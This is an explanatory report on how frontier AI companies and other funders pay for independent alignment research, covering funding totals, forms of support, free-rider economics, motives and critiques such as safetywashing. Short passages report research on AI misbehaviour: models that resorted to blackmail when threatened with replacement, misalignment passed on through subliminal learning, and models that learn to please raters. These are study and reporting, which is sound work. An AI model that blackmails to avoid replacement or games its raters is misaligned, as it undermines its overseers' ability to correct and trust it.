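# AI Companies as Funders of Independent Alignment Research

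## What is external alignment research, and who pays for it?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as intended and remain under human oversight. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Universities, non-profit institutes and small firms do the rest, and frontier developers provide part of the money, computing power and model access they rely on. Research is external when the people doing it are not employed by the company supporting it. For example, if a university physicist on an OpenAI grant writes a paper with an OpenAI employee, only the physicist's work is external.

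The need for alignment research comes from the way developers build AI models. Nobody writes a model's aims into it line by line. Developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well against examples and ratings, and a model can score well for reasons its makers did not intend. If people rate the answers, for instance, the model may learn to produce answers that look right to the raters, which is sometimes easier than being right. Open Philanthropy, in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), described the larger worry as AI systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people along the way. (Open Philanthropy, a foundation, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

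LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on one possible remedy, a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that a person can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, on the theory that a system with few aims of its own has little reason to deceive anyone. The design also tracks where web text came from and how far to trust it. Whether all this will work in a very capable system is an open question that the project aims to answer. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists it as one of three examples of the range of work the institute helps fund. In another, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues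 to apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The economists can do a good deal of their work on paper, but the Stanford team needs a lot of computing to test its method on models of meaningful size.

### What outsiders lack

Researchers at a frontier developer can study a model months before the public sees it, along with versions the company never releases. They can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and giving an answer. Most outsiders reach the model through an API, which lets one program send queries to another, and they see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out.

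A second difference is access to training data. An outsider can measure how much a model flatters its users, but an insider can also search the training data for the likely source of the flattery, remove those documents, retrain the model, and check whether the flattery stops. This experiment also requires more chips than most universities have. That scale may matter, because a method that aligns a small model can fail on a large one.

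Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, narrow the gap. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber capabilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An outsider with enough computing power can therefore examine the internals of a fairly recent model, though usually without its training data. But a problem that first appears in the most capable models stays out of outsiders' view until open-weight models catch up months later. How much this limits research depends on the topic. Some of the topics on which Open Philanthropy (2025) invited proposals, such as studying a model's "psychology" from its answers alone, require only queries, while others, such as monitoring activations, require access to the model's internals.

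### The funding picture

Nobody keeps a full account of who pays for external alignment research. The closest is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grant platform, last updated on 1 November 2026. It covers AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy work, some security work and training courses for newcomers. Many of its numbers are best guesses. Manifund also runs *Trace*, a database of individual grants, but AI assigns most of its subject labels, and the compilers estimate totals for funders that do not report. Neither source yet shows how much alignment research alone receives.

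Foundations and donor funds give by far the most. Manifund's table adds up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice because funds give to one another. More than half of the 2026 sum comes from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's 2025 figure for the foundation is higher, at $409 million, because it includes every grant from two of the foundation's funds. One large item that is plainly for alignment research is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving.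 For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, is the least certain entry. Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and model safety. By November it had not published a list of recipients, so the share for alignment research is unknown.

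Donations from people who grew rich from AI companies are harder to separate out, since they often pass through funds that other people run. The clearest recent figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors. In its main 2026 round, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, accounted for $34.1 million, and Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic, for $29 million. Both were already rich when they invested. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

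That could change quickly. The Next Web reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that Anthropic's founders and staff, together with the OpenAI Foundation, hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to about $37 billion, roughly twenty times the total in Manifund's table for 2026. But the estimate covers what they could give to all causes, and it gives little indication of how much will go to alignment research, or when.

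The rest of this report discusses Britain's government more often than any other, because of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It does its own research, funds research elsewhere, and tests companies' models before and after release. DSIT (2026) reported in July that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major frontier developers, and grown to over 100 technical staff.

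The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million a year, and HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), announced a further £120 million in October. This money supports all of the institute's work, including testing. The more relevant figure for outside researchers is the £27 million in the Alignment Project, an international grant programme that AISI leads and that companies and foundations also help fund. Canadian public money supports the same programme. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) reported $1 million for four Canadian projects. In the United States, two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million over one year for work on understanding and controlling AI. The worldwide total for government funding is unknown, but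 the whole Alignment Project is about a fiftieth of what Manifund expects foundations and donor funds to give in 2026 alone.

Company support is known only from scattered announcements. In the largest, in October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project. Mercor, which runs a platform of hired experts, committed $5 million to its own safety fund in September 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, started a fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million, but Manifund judges that the fund is winding down. The frontier developers' total spending on outside alignment research is unknown, as is how it compares with spending on their own alignment teams. On the published figures, NVIDIA's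 pledge averages $50 million a year, far more than the other company contributions but only about a twentieth of Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026. Even that comparison somewhat overstates NVIDIA's support, because its pledge is in computing rather than cash.

### The forms company support takes

An in-kind contribution is goods or services, such as computing power or model access, given instead of cash. Companies give both cash and in-kind contributions, and they also invest.

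| Form | What it costs the giver | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | The full sum | Pay salaries, buy equipment, rent computing from any supplier |
| Compute credits (prepaid rights to use a provider's cloud computers) | Electricity and upkeep, plus lost rent if a paying customer wanted the machines | Train and test models on that provider's machines |
| API credits (prepaid rights to send queries to a company's AI model) | The computing needed to answer the queries, usually less than their list price | Run large experiments on the giver's models, without seeing inside them |
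| Deeper model access | Little money, but engineers' time and a risk of leaks | Test unreleased models, read activations or train a model further, as the agreement allows |
| Staff time | Salaries, and delay to the staff's other work | Get advice from people who know how the company built the model |
| Equity investment | Cash, in return for shares that may gain or lose value | Meet any business expense, with the investor as part-owner |

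Cash is the most flexible of these for a university or a charity, neither of which has shares to sell. In-kind support can be worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver, which is a good reason to offer it but makes announcements hard to interpret. Companies usually value credits at list price. The real cost is close to that if customers were waiting to use the machines, but only a fraction of it if the machines would otherwise have stood idle, and outsiders can rarely tell which was the case.

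NVIDIA's pledge, for example, will give researchers computing capacity, supplied by British cloud companies, but no grant payments, according to EconoTimes in *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). A laboratory can use such a gift to run far larger experiments, but not to pay doctoral students. The announcement also included planned investments in five British start-ups, which differ from the gift of computing capacity because NVIDIA would hold a stake in each company.

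API credits can reach a similar size. HM Treasury announced £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new British laboratory that will apply AI to biological threats. The laboratory will work on biosecurity rather than alignment. On paper, the companies are contributing up to twice as much as the state, but they set the price of the credits themselves.

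Deeper access rarely appears in funding tables because it has no obvious price, but it may be the contribution outsiders can least replace. A foundation can buy queries or rent chips on the open market, but money alone doesn't entitle it to an unreleased model. The AI Security Institute lists early access to leading models among its main resources, alongside its budget, and says that working closely with companies gives it "privileged access" to their development approaches.

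### Pooling, earmarking and conflicts of interest

A company can support a researcher directly or through a pooled fund, such as the Alignment Project, which spends several contributors' money through one programme. The recipient of a pooled grant deals with the programme, whereas an organisation with several separate funders answers to each on that funder's terms. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, is an example of the latter. It secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

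Contributors earmark money when they restrict it to particular topics, projects or recipients. NVIDIA earmarked its pledge by subject and country. *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (The News International, 2026) described the pledge as support for British academic laboratories that work on the safety of agents. Contributors can also earmark money inside a pooled fund, which makes the fund less independent than its name suggests. In-kind support can restrict research even when the giver attaches no conditions. Credits for OpenAI's API pay for the use of OpenAI's models, so a researcher who depends on them will tend to study those models, regardless of which question is most pressing.

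A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as income, could affect a professional judgement, whether or not it does. Saying that someone has one is not an accusation of misconduct. For example, a researcher might test whether a company's model hides dangerous abilities while depending on the same company for next year's API credits. The credits give the researcher a reason to prefer one answer over another, when their job is to get the answer right. The conflict begins when the researcher accepts the credits, before any test has run, and it remains even if the published result is damning. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in one of the parties to a case steps aside, and this is not treated as an admission of wrongdoing.

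Institutions can have conflicts of interest as well. AISI tests frontier developers' models and needs their cooperation to see new ones early, and some of these developers also contribute to the grant programme it leads. A contribution could in principle affect which projects AISI funds or how it reports on the contributor's model. These are separate judgements, often made by different people, and a rule that protects one may not protect the other.

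## Why do AI companies fund alignment research outside the company?

### The companies' own reasons

OpenAI gave its reasons in February 2026, when it announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says that no single organisation can make AGI safe and beneficial. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) OpenAI considers companies with frontier models and a great deal of computing power well suited to research that needs them, and it puts much of its internal effort into methods that can keep pace as models improve. But it says laboratories have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of research, such as conceptual and theoretical work, and speculative ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans.

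The economic principle of comparative advantage is one reason to fund outside research. An OpenAI researcher may be as good at complexity theory as a university professor, but time the researcher spends on theory is unavailable for experiments on unreleased models, which the professor can't run. Both kinds of work go faster if the professor does the theory, even if the company's staff are better at everything.

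The last step in OpenAI's argument is that today's dominant methods may not work on much more capable systems, in which case it would matter a good deal that other people had been doing "uncorrelated" work. If a company's main method has a 30% chance of failing and a second method rests on the same assumptions, the two will probably fail together, so the risk of having nothing that works stays near 30%. If the second method has the same chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the risk that both fail drops to 9%. Staff who share models, managers and a research plan are likely to share assumptions too, which is a reason to look outside the company for the second method. It is less certain how independent outside researchers are in practice, since many of them study the same companies' models and read the same papers.

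These are good reasons for someone to fund outside researchers, but weaker reasons for OpenAI to do it, since foundations already give far more. OpenAI's reasons for contributing are mostly practical. AISI already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, so extra money would fund more projects in the current round.

Anthropic has written less specifically about outside research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it argued that safety researchers need access to frontier models because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level. It also argued that nobody yet knows how hard alignment will be, and so favoured a range of approaches. In 2024 it offered to pay other organisations to design tests of AI models, for the more direct reason that demand for good safety tests exceeded supply and new ones would help the whole field.

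Anthropic's legal form also gives its directors room to spend money on research that will never earn it back. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, it told investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, which is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This doesn't oblige the directors to fund outsiders, and they could pursue the same purpose entirely with Anthropic's own staff.

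### The public-good problem

Anthropic's remark about helping the whole field raises a difficulty, because developers can benefit from published alignment research without funding it. Such research is close to what economists call a public good, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for anyone else. If a university team finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, every developer can use it.

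Suppose four companies can each spend £1 million on research, and each £1 million yields £3 million of benefit, which the four share equally. A company that pays alone gets back £0.75 million, a loss of £0.25 million, while its three rivals gain £0.75 million each at no cost. If all four pay, each receives £3 million for its £1 million. The table shows one company's net result, depending on what the others do.

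| Other companies that pay | Net result if this company pays | Net result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −£0.25 million | £0 |
| One | £0.5 million | £0.75 million |
| Two | £1.25 million | £1.5 million |
| Three | £2 million | £2.25 million |

The company is £0.25 million better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. If all four companies reason this way, none will fund anything, and each will miss a gain of £2 million.

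The result depends on how the companies share the benefit. A company that expects 40% of it gets back £1.2 million for the £1 million it spends, so it will pay even if no other company does. Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), concluded from cases like this that the largest members of a group tend to bear more than their share of the cost. The example includes only the four companies, but much of the harm from misaligned AI would fall on other people. This gives governments a reason to pay for the research even where companies have none.

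A pooled fund spares each company the cost of finding and reviewing projects, and it lets contributors see what the others have given. It can also make pledging each company's best choice if the pledges take effect only when all four companies have pledged. A company that holds back then stops the whole fund and loses its own £2 million gain. Matching can make it worthwhile for a company to pay even if no other company does. If a government adds £1 for every £1 from a company, then £1 million of company money pays for £2 million of research, which yields £6 million of benefit. The company's quarter of that is £1.5 million, more than the £1 million it paid.

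But a fund that accepts whatever companies offer has neither rule. A company that gives another £1 million still gets back only £0.75 million, and rivals that gave nothing can read the papers. A company can also free-ride by contributing a token sum and leaving the rest to others. Unless contributions are compulsory, the fund depends on contributors getting something that non-contributors don't.

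### What a contributor gains for itself

In the example, that something needs to be worth only £0.25 million for each £1 million a company gives, and a better reputation could easily be worth that much. Businesses that let an AI model handle their customers' data need to trust its maker, and a contribution to a fund run by government scientists is more persuasive than an advertisement. Such a contribution is also cheap. OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, according to audited accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Its grant to the Alignment Project was about 0.13% of that.

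Recruitment may matter even more, because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that many employees joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they came to feel that the company wasn't living up to it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Supporting outside research is one way to show staff that the mission is real, and it also helps train people the company may later hire.

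AI companies have several reasons to want goodwill from governments, which regulate them, test their models and buy their products. A gift to the Alignment Project supports a British ministry's programme, and officials there are likely to remember who gave. Bad relations with a government can do a company serious harm. Nolan noted that Anthropic included its legal fight with the US Department of War among the risks it described to investors. Even without a bargain, regular contact and a record of being helpful may be enough to get a company a hearing.

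Some alignment research also makes products better. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers did much to develop the method, and it became central to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This gives companies a commercial reason to fund a wide range of alignment ideas, even if most of them lead nowhere.

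Cloud providers could hope to gain customers. The UK AI Security Institute lists Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, among the Alignment Project's backers, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. A laboratory that learns to run its experiments on one provider's machines may stay there when the free credits run out. But the direct sales are worth very little. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about 250 customers that each bring in more than $10 million a year, whereas a typical Alignment Project grant totals between £50,000 and £1 million.

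The cloud providers have a financial stake in the whole AI industry. By Zitron's account, OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft came to $17.2 billion in 2025, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the public came to distrust AI, the cloud providers would lose far more than they could earn from universities.

The least flattering explanation is that companies give to weaken the case for regulation. Legislators are more likely to act on a problem when they think nobody else is dealing with it, and a well-funded voluntary programme lets an industry argue that a law would be premature. The stakes are large enough to justify trying this even with a slim chance of success. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue for 2026 at $5.7 billion,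 or $1.9 billion a month. If a new law would cost OpenAI one month's revenue, a $7.5 million grant would pay for itself if it cut the chance of that law by 0.4 percentage points. No outsider could detect an effect that small, so the absence of visible influence is weak evidence against this motive.

### Telling the motives apart

Each motive should still leave some trace in what a company does.

| Motive | Behaviour that would favour it |
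|---|---|
| Filling gaps in the company's own research | It pays for topics that its own staff neglect, and its staff then read and use the results |
| Insurance against the failure of its methods | It pays people who doubt those methods, and changes its plans when they turn out to be right |
| Providing a public good | It offers to give more if rivals do, and supports binding rules for sharing the cost |
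| Reputation | It prefers programmes that name their donors, and stops giving when public attention moves on |
| Recruitment | It favours young researchers in the fields it hires from, and later hires many of them |
| Goodwill with governments | It gives through public bodies when private funds would do as well, and times its gifts to contracts or legislation |
| Better products | It earmarks money for problems its customers complain about |
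| New customers | It gives credits for its own services and refuses to give cash |
| Weaker regulation | Its lobbyists cite the contributions as a reason to reject binding rules |

OpenAI's grant fits some of these motives better than others. The grant was money, so the hope of new customers explains little of it. The Alignment Project covers subjects such as complexity theory, cryptography and cognitive science, most of which have little to do with next year's products. That counts in favour of OpenAI's stated reasons. But OpenAI also announced the grant publicly and gave it to a government-led programme, as a company seeking a good reputation and friendly officials would. OpenAI's practical reason, that AISI had proposals ready to fund, explains the choice of programme just as well.

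Stronger evidence of a company's motives would come from grants that do not help its reputation. A company that cared only about its reputation would have little reason to give anonymously, or to renew its support for a team that had just published an embarrassing finding about its model. Even then, the company is unlikely to have a single motive. A research director may approve a grant for the theorems while the policy team approves the same grant for the goodwill.

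### The charge of safetywashing

Safetywashing, a word modelled on "greenwashing", means using safety work to look more responsible than one is. Critics who make this charge about outside grants can accept that the research is good and still object to what the company gets in exchange. For a few million dollars, it can associate itself with respected scientists while it spends billions making its models more capable. People who hear about the grant may then press less hard for costlier measures, such as delaying a release.

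Another version of the charge is that work labeled as safety may only make models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities. On many of the safety tests, the more capable models scored higher. A company could therefore build a stronger model, as it already planned to do, and report the higher score as progress on safety. Likewise, if a company pays outsiders to raise scores on such a test, it may be funding better products and labeling the work as safety research.

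The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's public warnings with its message to investors in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and concluded that the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's business plan centers on having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. He also found that Anthropic would voluntarily accept outside evaluators inside the company, but would take the other steps in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. A critic will see that condition as an excuse, but by the logic of the public-good example, a well-meaning company with competitors would also set it. Anthropic did tell investors, on the cover of its S-1, that it must weigh other interests against their profits.

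Defenders of company funding reply that a theorem is equally true whatever the funder's motives, even if OpenAI wanted only good publicity. They can add that public credit is part of what makes giving worthwhile for a company, so companies would probably give less if the public were suspicious of every contribution.

These replies are sound, but they cover only the benefits of the funding. If a grant of a few million pounds helped delay a law that would have prevented serious harm, the research would have to be very good to make up for it. The disagreement is mostly about whether companies give money in addition to taking more demanding measures or instead of taking them, and a grant announcement can't show which.

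### How large are the contributions?

Critics often point to the small size of the grants. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to Zitron. The $7.5 million grant is 0.04% of the 2025 figure, or about three and a half hours of spending. OpenAI spent another $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 龙 reported, and at that rate the grant would cover less than two hours.

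The figures for Anthropic are less exact. Its S-1 filing shows that compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent roughly $4.5 billion or more on computing for research in those six months, not counting salaries. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion (Josh You of Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The Alignment Project's list of backers gives no amount for Anthropic, but a gift the size of OpenAI's would equal less than 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of the year.

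In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations, out of $17.5 billion in operating expenses (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is more than 250 times OpenAI's grant, but it covers donations to charity in general, and the share that will reach alignment research is unknown.

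OpenAI could easily afford the grant. It could have given ten times as much and still spent less than half of one per cent of its 2025 research budget, so affordability didn't determine the grant's size. The grant is also weak evidence of how much OpenAI cares, because a company that cared only slightly could have made it too.

They don't show that OpenAI was insincere, or that the money did little good. A frontier developer's research and development spending goes largely to training runs, and theory costs almost nothing by comparison. OpenAI's $7.5 million made up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, enough for at least five of its largest typical grants or more than a hundred of its smallest. A fairer comparison would be with what OpenAI spends on its own alignment research, but it doesn't publish that figure. It would also help to know how many good proposals the Alignment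 Project turned down for lack of money. A larger grant might have achieved little if there were few, but if there were many, the size of the grant is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the problem needs "all hands on deck".

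## What do the companies fund through programmes of their own?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both funded outside alignment research without a government's help, by writing a call for proposals, choosing the winners and paying them. These programmes are a useful baseline for judging public ones, because a company running its own programme can keep as much control as it wants. The important details are who chooses the recipients, what the recipients may do with their results, and how much money there is.

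### Anthropic's fellowship

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays engineers and researchers to work on a safety question for four months with a mentor from the company. Anthropic reports more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It chooses them mainly for their research ability, and applicants don't need a PhD or earlier publications. The next cohort starts in January 2027.

In its call for applications due in January 2026, Anthropic offered fellows a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or C$4,300 in Canada. Fellows also get about $15,000 a month for computing. A fellow in the United States therefore costs roughly $125,000, made up of $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing. At that rate, 200 fellows would have cost about $25 million, which is not far below the Alignment Project's total of about $36 million. The actual figure is probably lower, since Anthropic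 offered its first fellows only $2,100 a week, but counting the mentors' time would raise it.

Anthropic has a large say in what the fellows study. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and develops it with the mentor who proposed it. Some of the results are useful outside the company. A project on "subliminal learning", for example, matters to any developer that trains one model on another's output. Fellows used a model that favoured owls to generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. The same thing happened with misaligned behaviour, even after careful filtering of the data, but only when both models came from the same base model.

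Other projects have helped Anthropic more directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic made this a key part of the protections it applies to models that might help someone build weapons. Funding such work is reasonable, but a programme that selects projects this way will tend to neglect questions that don't interest Anthropic's staff.

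More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship. The rest may have unfinished projects, results not worth publishing, or results that Anthropic preferred to keep private. Anthropic says each project aims to produce a public output, such as a paper, but that aim doesn't give fellows a right to publish. Its programme page doesn't cover who owns the results.

Fellows have published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. In one project they placed 16 frontier models in simulated offices, gave them control of email accounts and threatened to replace them. Models from several developers, including Anthropic, resorted to blackmail. But Anthropic promoted the study itself, so it is better evidence that the company tolerates bad news about AI in general than that a fellow could publish over its objections.

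The programme also helps Anthropic recruit. Over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic, and the company says it has helped many more find safety jobs elsewhere. A fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to please the mentor, whatever the publication terms are. This makes the fellowship a borderline case of external research. Fellows are not permanent Anthropic staff, but they have less freedom to choose a topic than a professor with a grant.

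The fellowship also doesn't solve the problem of access, because fellows mostly use open-weight models and public APIs. Some fellows don't work on alignment at all. The University of Southern California's engineering school listed five tracks for the fellowship's January cohort, including reinforcement learning, the performance of machine-learning systems, and economics and policy (USC Viterbi, 2026).

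### Credits and paid evaluations

Researchers who want to keep their own topic and employer can apply to Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, which gives free API credits for work on safety and alignment. Anthropic decides which applications to accept. In July 2026 it still listed free credits for researchers among its public-benefit activities, but did not say how much it gives away.

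Under Anthropic's ordinary terms of service, customers own the outputs they get from Claude, its AI model. This is generous to researchers who want to publish studies of Claude's answers. But Anthropic restricts the use of those outputs to build competing models, which could affect researchers who want to train one model on another's answers, as the owl experiment required.

Anthropic's third offer is money for outside organisations that design tests of AI models. The company opened this initiative in July 2024 and asked for tests of misalignment and of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It announced no total, said it would fit the funding to each project, and offered applicants the chance to work with its experts. Anthropic still describes the initiative, in general terms, as active, but there is no known public list of recipients or amounts.

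Of the three programmes, this one creates the most direct conflict of interest. A fellow may study any model, but Anthropic will use a good test of dangerous abilities on its own products, and the result can affect whether it releases them. A company that pays for tests can favour organisations whose tests its models are likely to pass, even without meaning to. But Anthropic also has a strong interest in learning about a dangerous ability before its customers do, so a test that misses the danger is of little use. Publishing the tests would help because other people could check whether they were too easy.

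### OpenAI's grants before and after May 2024

OpenAI's main grant programme for alignment was the Superalignment Fast Grants, which it announced in December 2023 with $10 million and the backing of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. University laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applications closed in February 2024, and OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks.

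The programme took its name and much of its agenda from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The team had just published an experiment on one of the programme's topics, whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled the training examples for GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 learned to do much better than its supervisor and came close to GPT-3.5. The grants would pay outsiders to extend this research, and to work on interpreting models' internals and using AI to help people check AI.

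OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power. Leike moved to Anthropic, which now quotes his praise of the Fellows Program at the top of the program's application page.

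OpenAI never announced a second round of Fast Grants. The first recipients could carry on with their work, but the Superalignment team lasted ten months, and the people best placed to use the results had left or changed jobs. Any programme that depends on one team inside a company has this weakness, especially if it funds doctorates, which take four or five years.

OpenAI's current programmes are more modest. In April 2026 the company announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI selects the fellows and gives them a stipend, computing support, mentoring and API credits, but no access to its internal systems. It expects each fellow to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. The design is close to Anthropic's and raises the same doubts about the choice of topics and about fellows' hopes of a job.

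OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits to people studying the responsible use of AI, including alignment. How much research this pays for depends on the experiment. If a model costs $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), $1,000 buys 100 million tokens. That covers 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, which is plenty for a study of flattery. But an AI agent can use a million tokens on one long task, so the same credits would pay for only 100 attempts.

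After the Fast Grants, OpenAI's next known contribution to alignment research on that scale was its 2026 grant to the Alignment Project. By then it had no large alignment grant programme of its own.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

The other large developers mostly support alignment research, if at all, through general programmes for universities. Google DeepMind has no known grant programme of its own for outside alignment research. Google offers Academic Research Awards across computer science, and some calls have included trust and safety. Google staff choose the winners, but the awards are unrestricted gifts to the university, so the company keeps no formal control over the results.

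In 2023, Microsoft launched Accelerating Foundation Models Research, which gave academics access to large models through Azure, its cloud service. Aligning AI with human values was one of the programme's goals, alongside scientific discovery and better human–computer interaction. It is unclear whether Microsoft still accepts new proposals.

Amazon gives universities cash and cloud credits through the Amazon Research Awards, which are unrestricted gifts and cover many subjects. Its most relevant effort was the 2025 Nova AI Challenge, a competition for which it chose ten university teams and gave each $250,000 plus cloud credits. Five teams built coding assistants meant to refuse harmful requests and write secure code, and the other five tried to make them fail. This is safety research, though it is closer to security than to studying whether a model has the aims its makers intended.

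Meta and xAI have no known grant or fellowship programme for alignment. Meta has, however, helped outside researchers by releasing the weights of many of its Llama models, which they can study without applying to anyone. Meta also can't withdraw a copy from a laboratory that publishes unwelcome findings.

### The AI Safety Fund

Companies can also pool their money without government involvement. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, announced the AI Safety Fund. The initial sum of just over $10 million also included philanthropic money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund's first purpose was to pay for better ways of testing models, especially for dangerous abilities.

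At first the companies gave the job of running the fund to the Meridian Institute, a non-profit that specialised in bringing opposing parties together. A committee that included outside experts and people from AI companies advised it, so the companies had some influence but not the final decision. This arrangement was closer to arm's-length funding, in which a contributor has no say over who is funded or what is published, than anything Anthropic or OpenAI runs alone.

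That separation ended in 2025, when Meridian closed and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund's management. The Forum can still ask outside experts to review proposals, and because it has several members, no single company can easily steer a grant. But the members share some interests. For example, none of them would welcome a project that argued for much stricter regulation of frontier developers, and the Forum, which now awards the grants, depends on their support.

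In its latest known round, in late 2025, the Forum announced 11 grants worth a little over $5 million, averaging about $450,000 each. They covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as fake images. Only the work on agents has much to do with alignment. The round used about half of the sum announced in 2023, and Manifund judges that the fund is winding down, which suggests that the companies have not replaced that money. This fits the public-good problem, since four companies that agreed on the need for shared research, and already had a body to organise it, raised less together than the Alignment Project later did.

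### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

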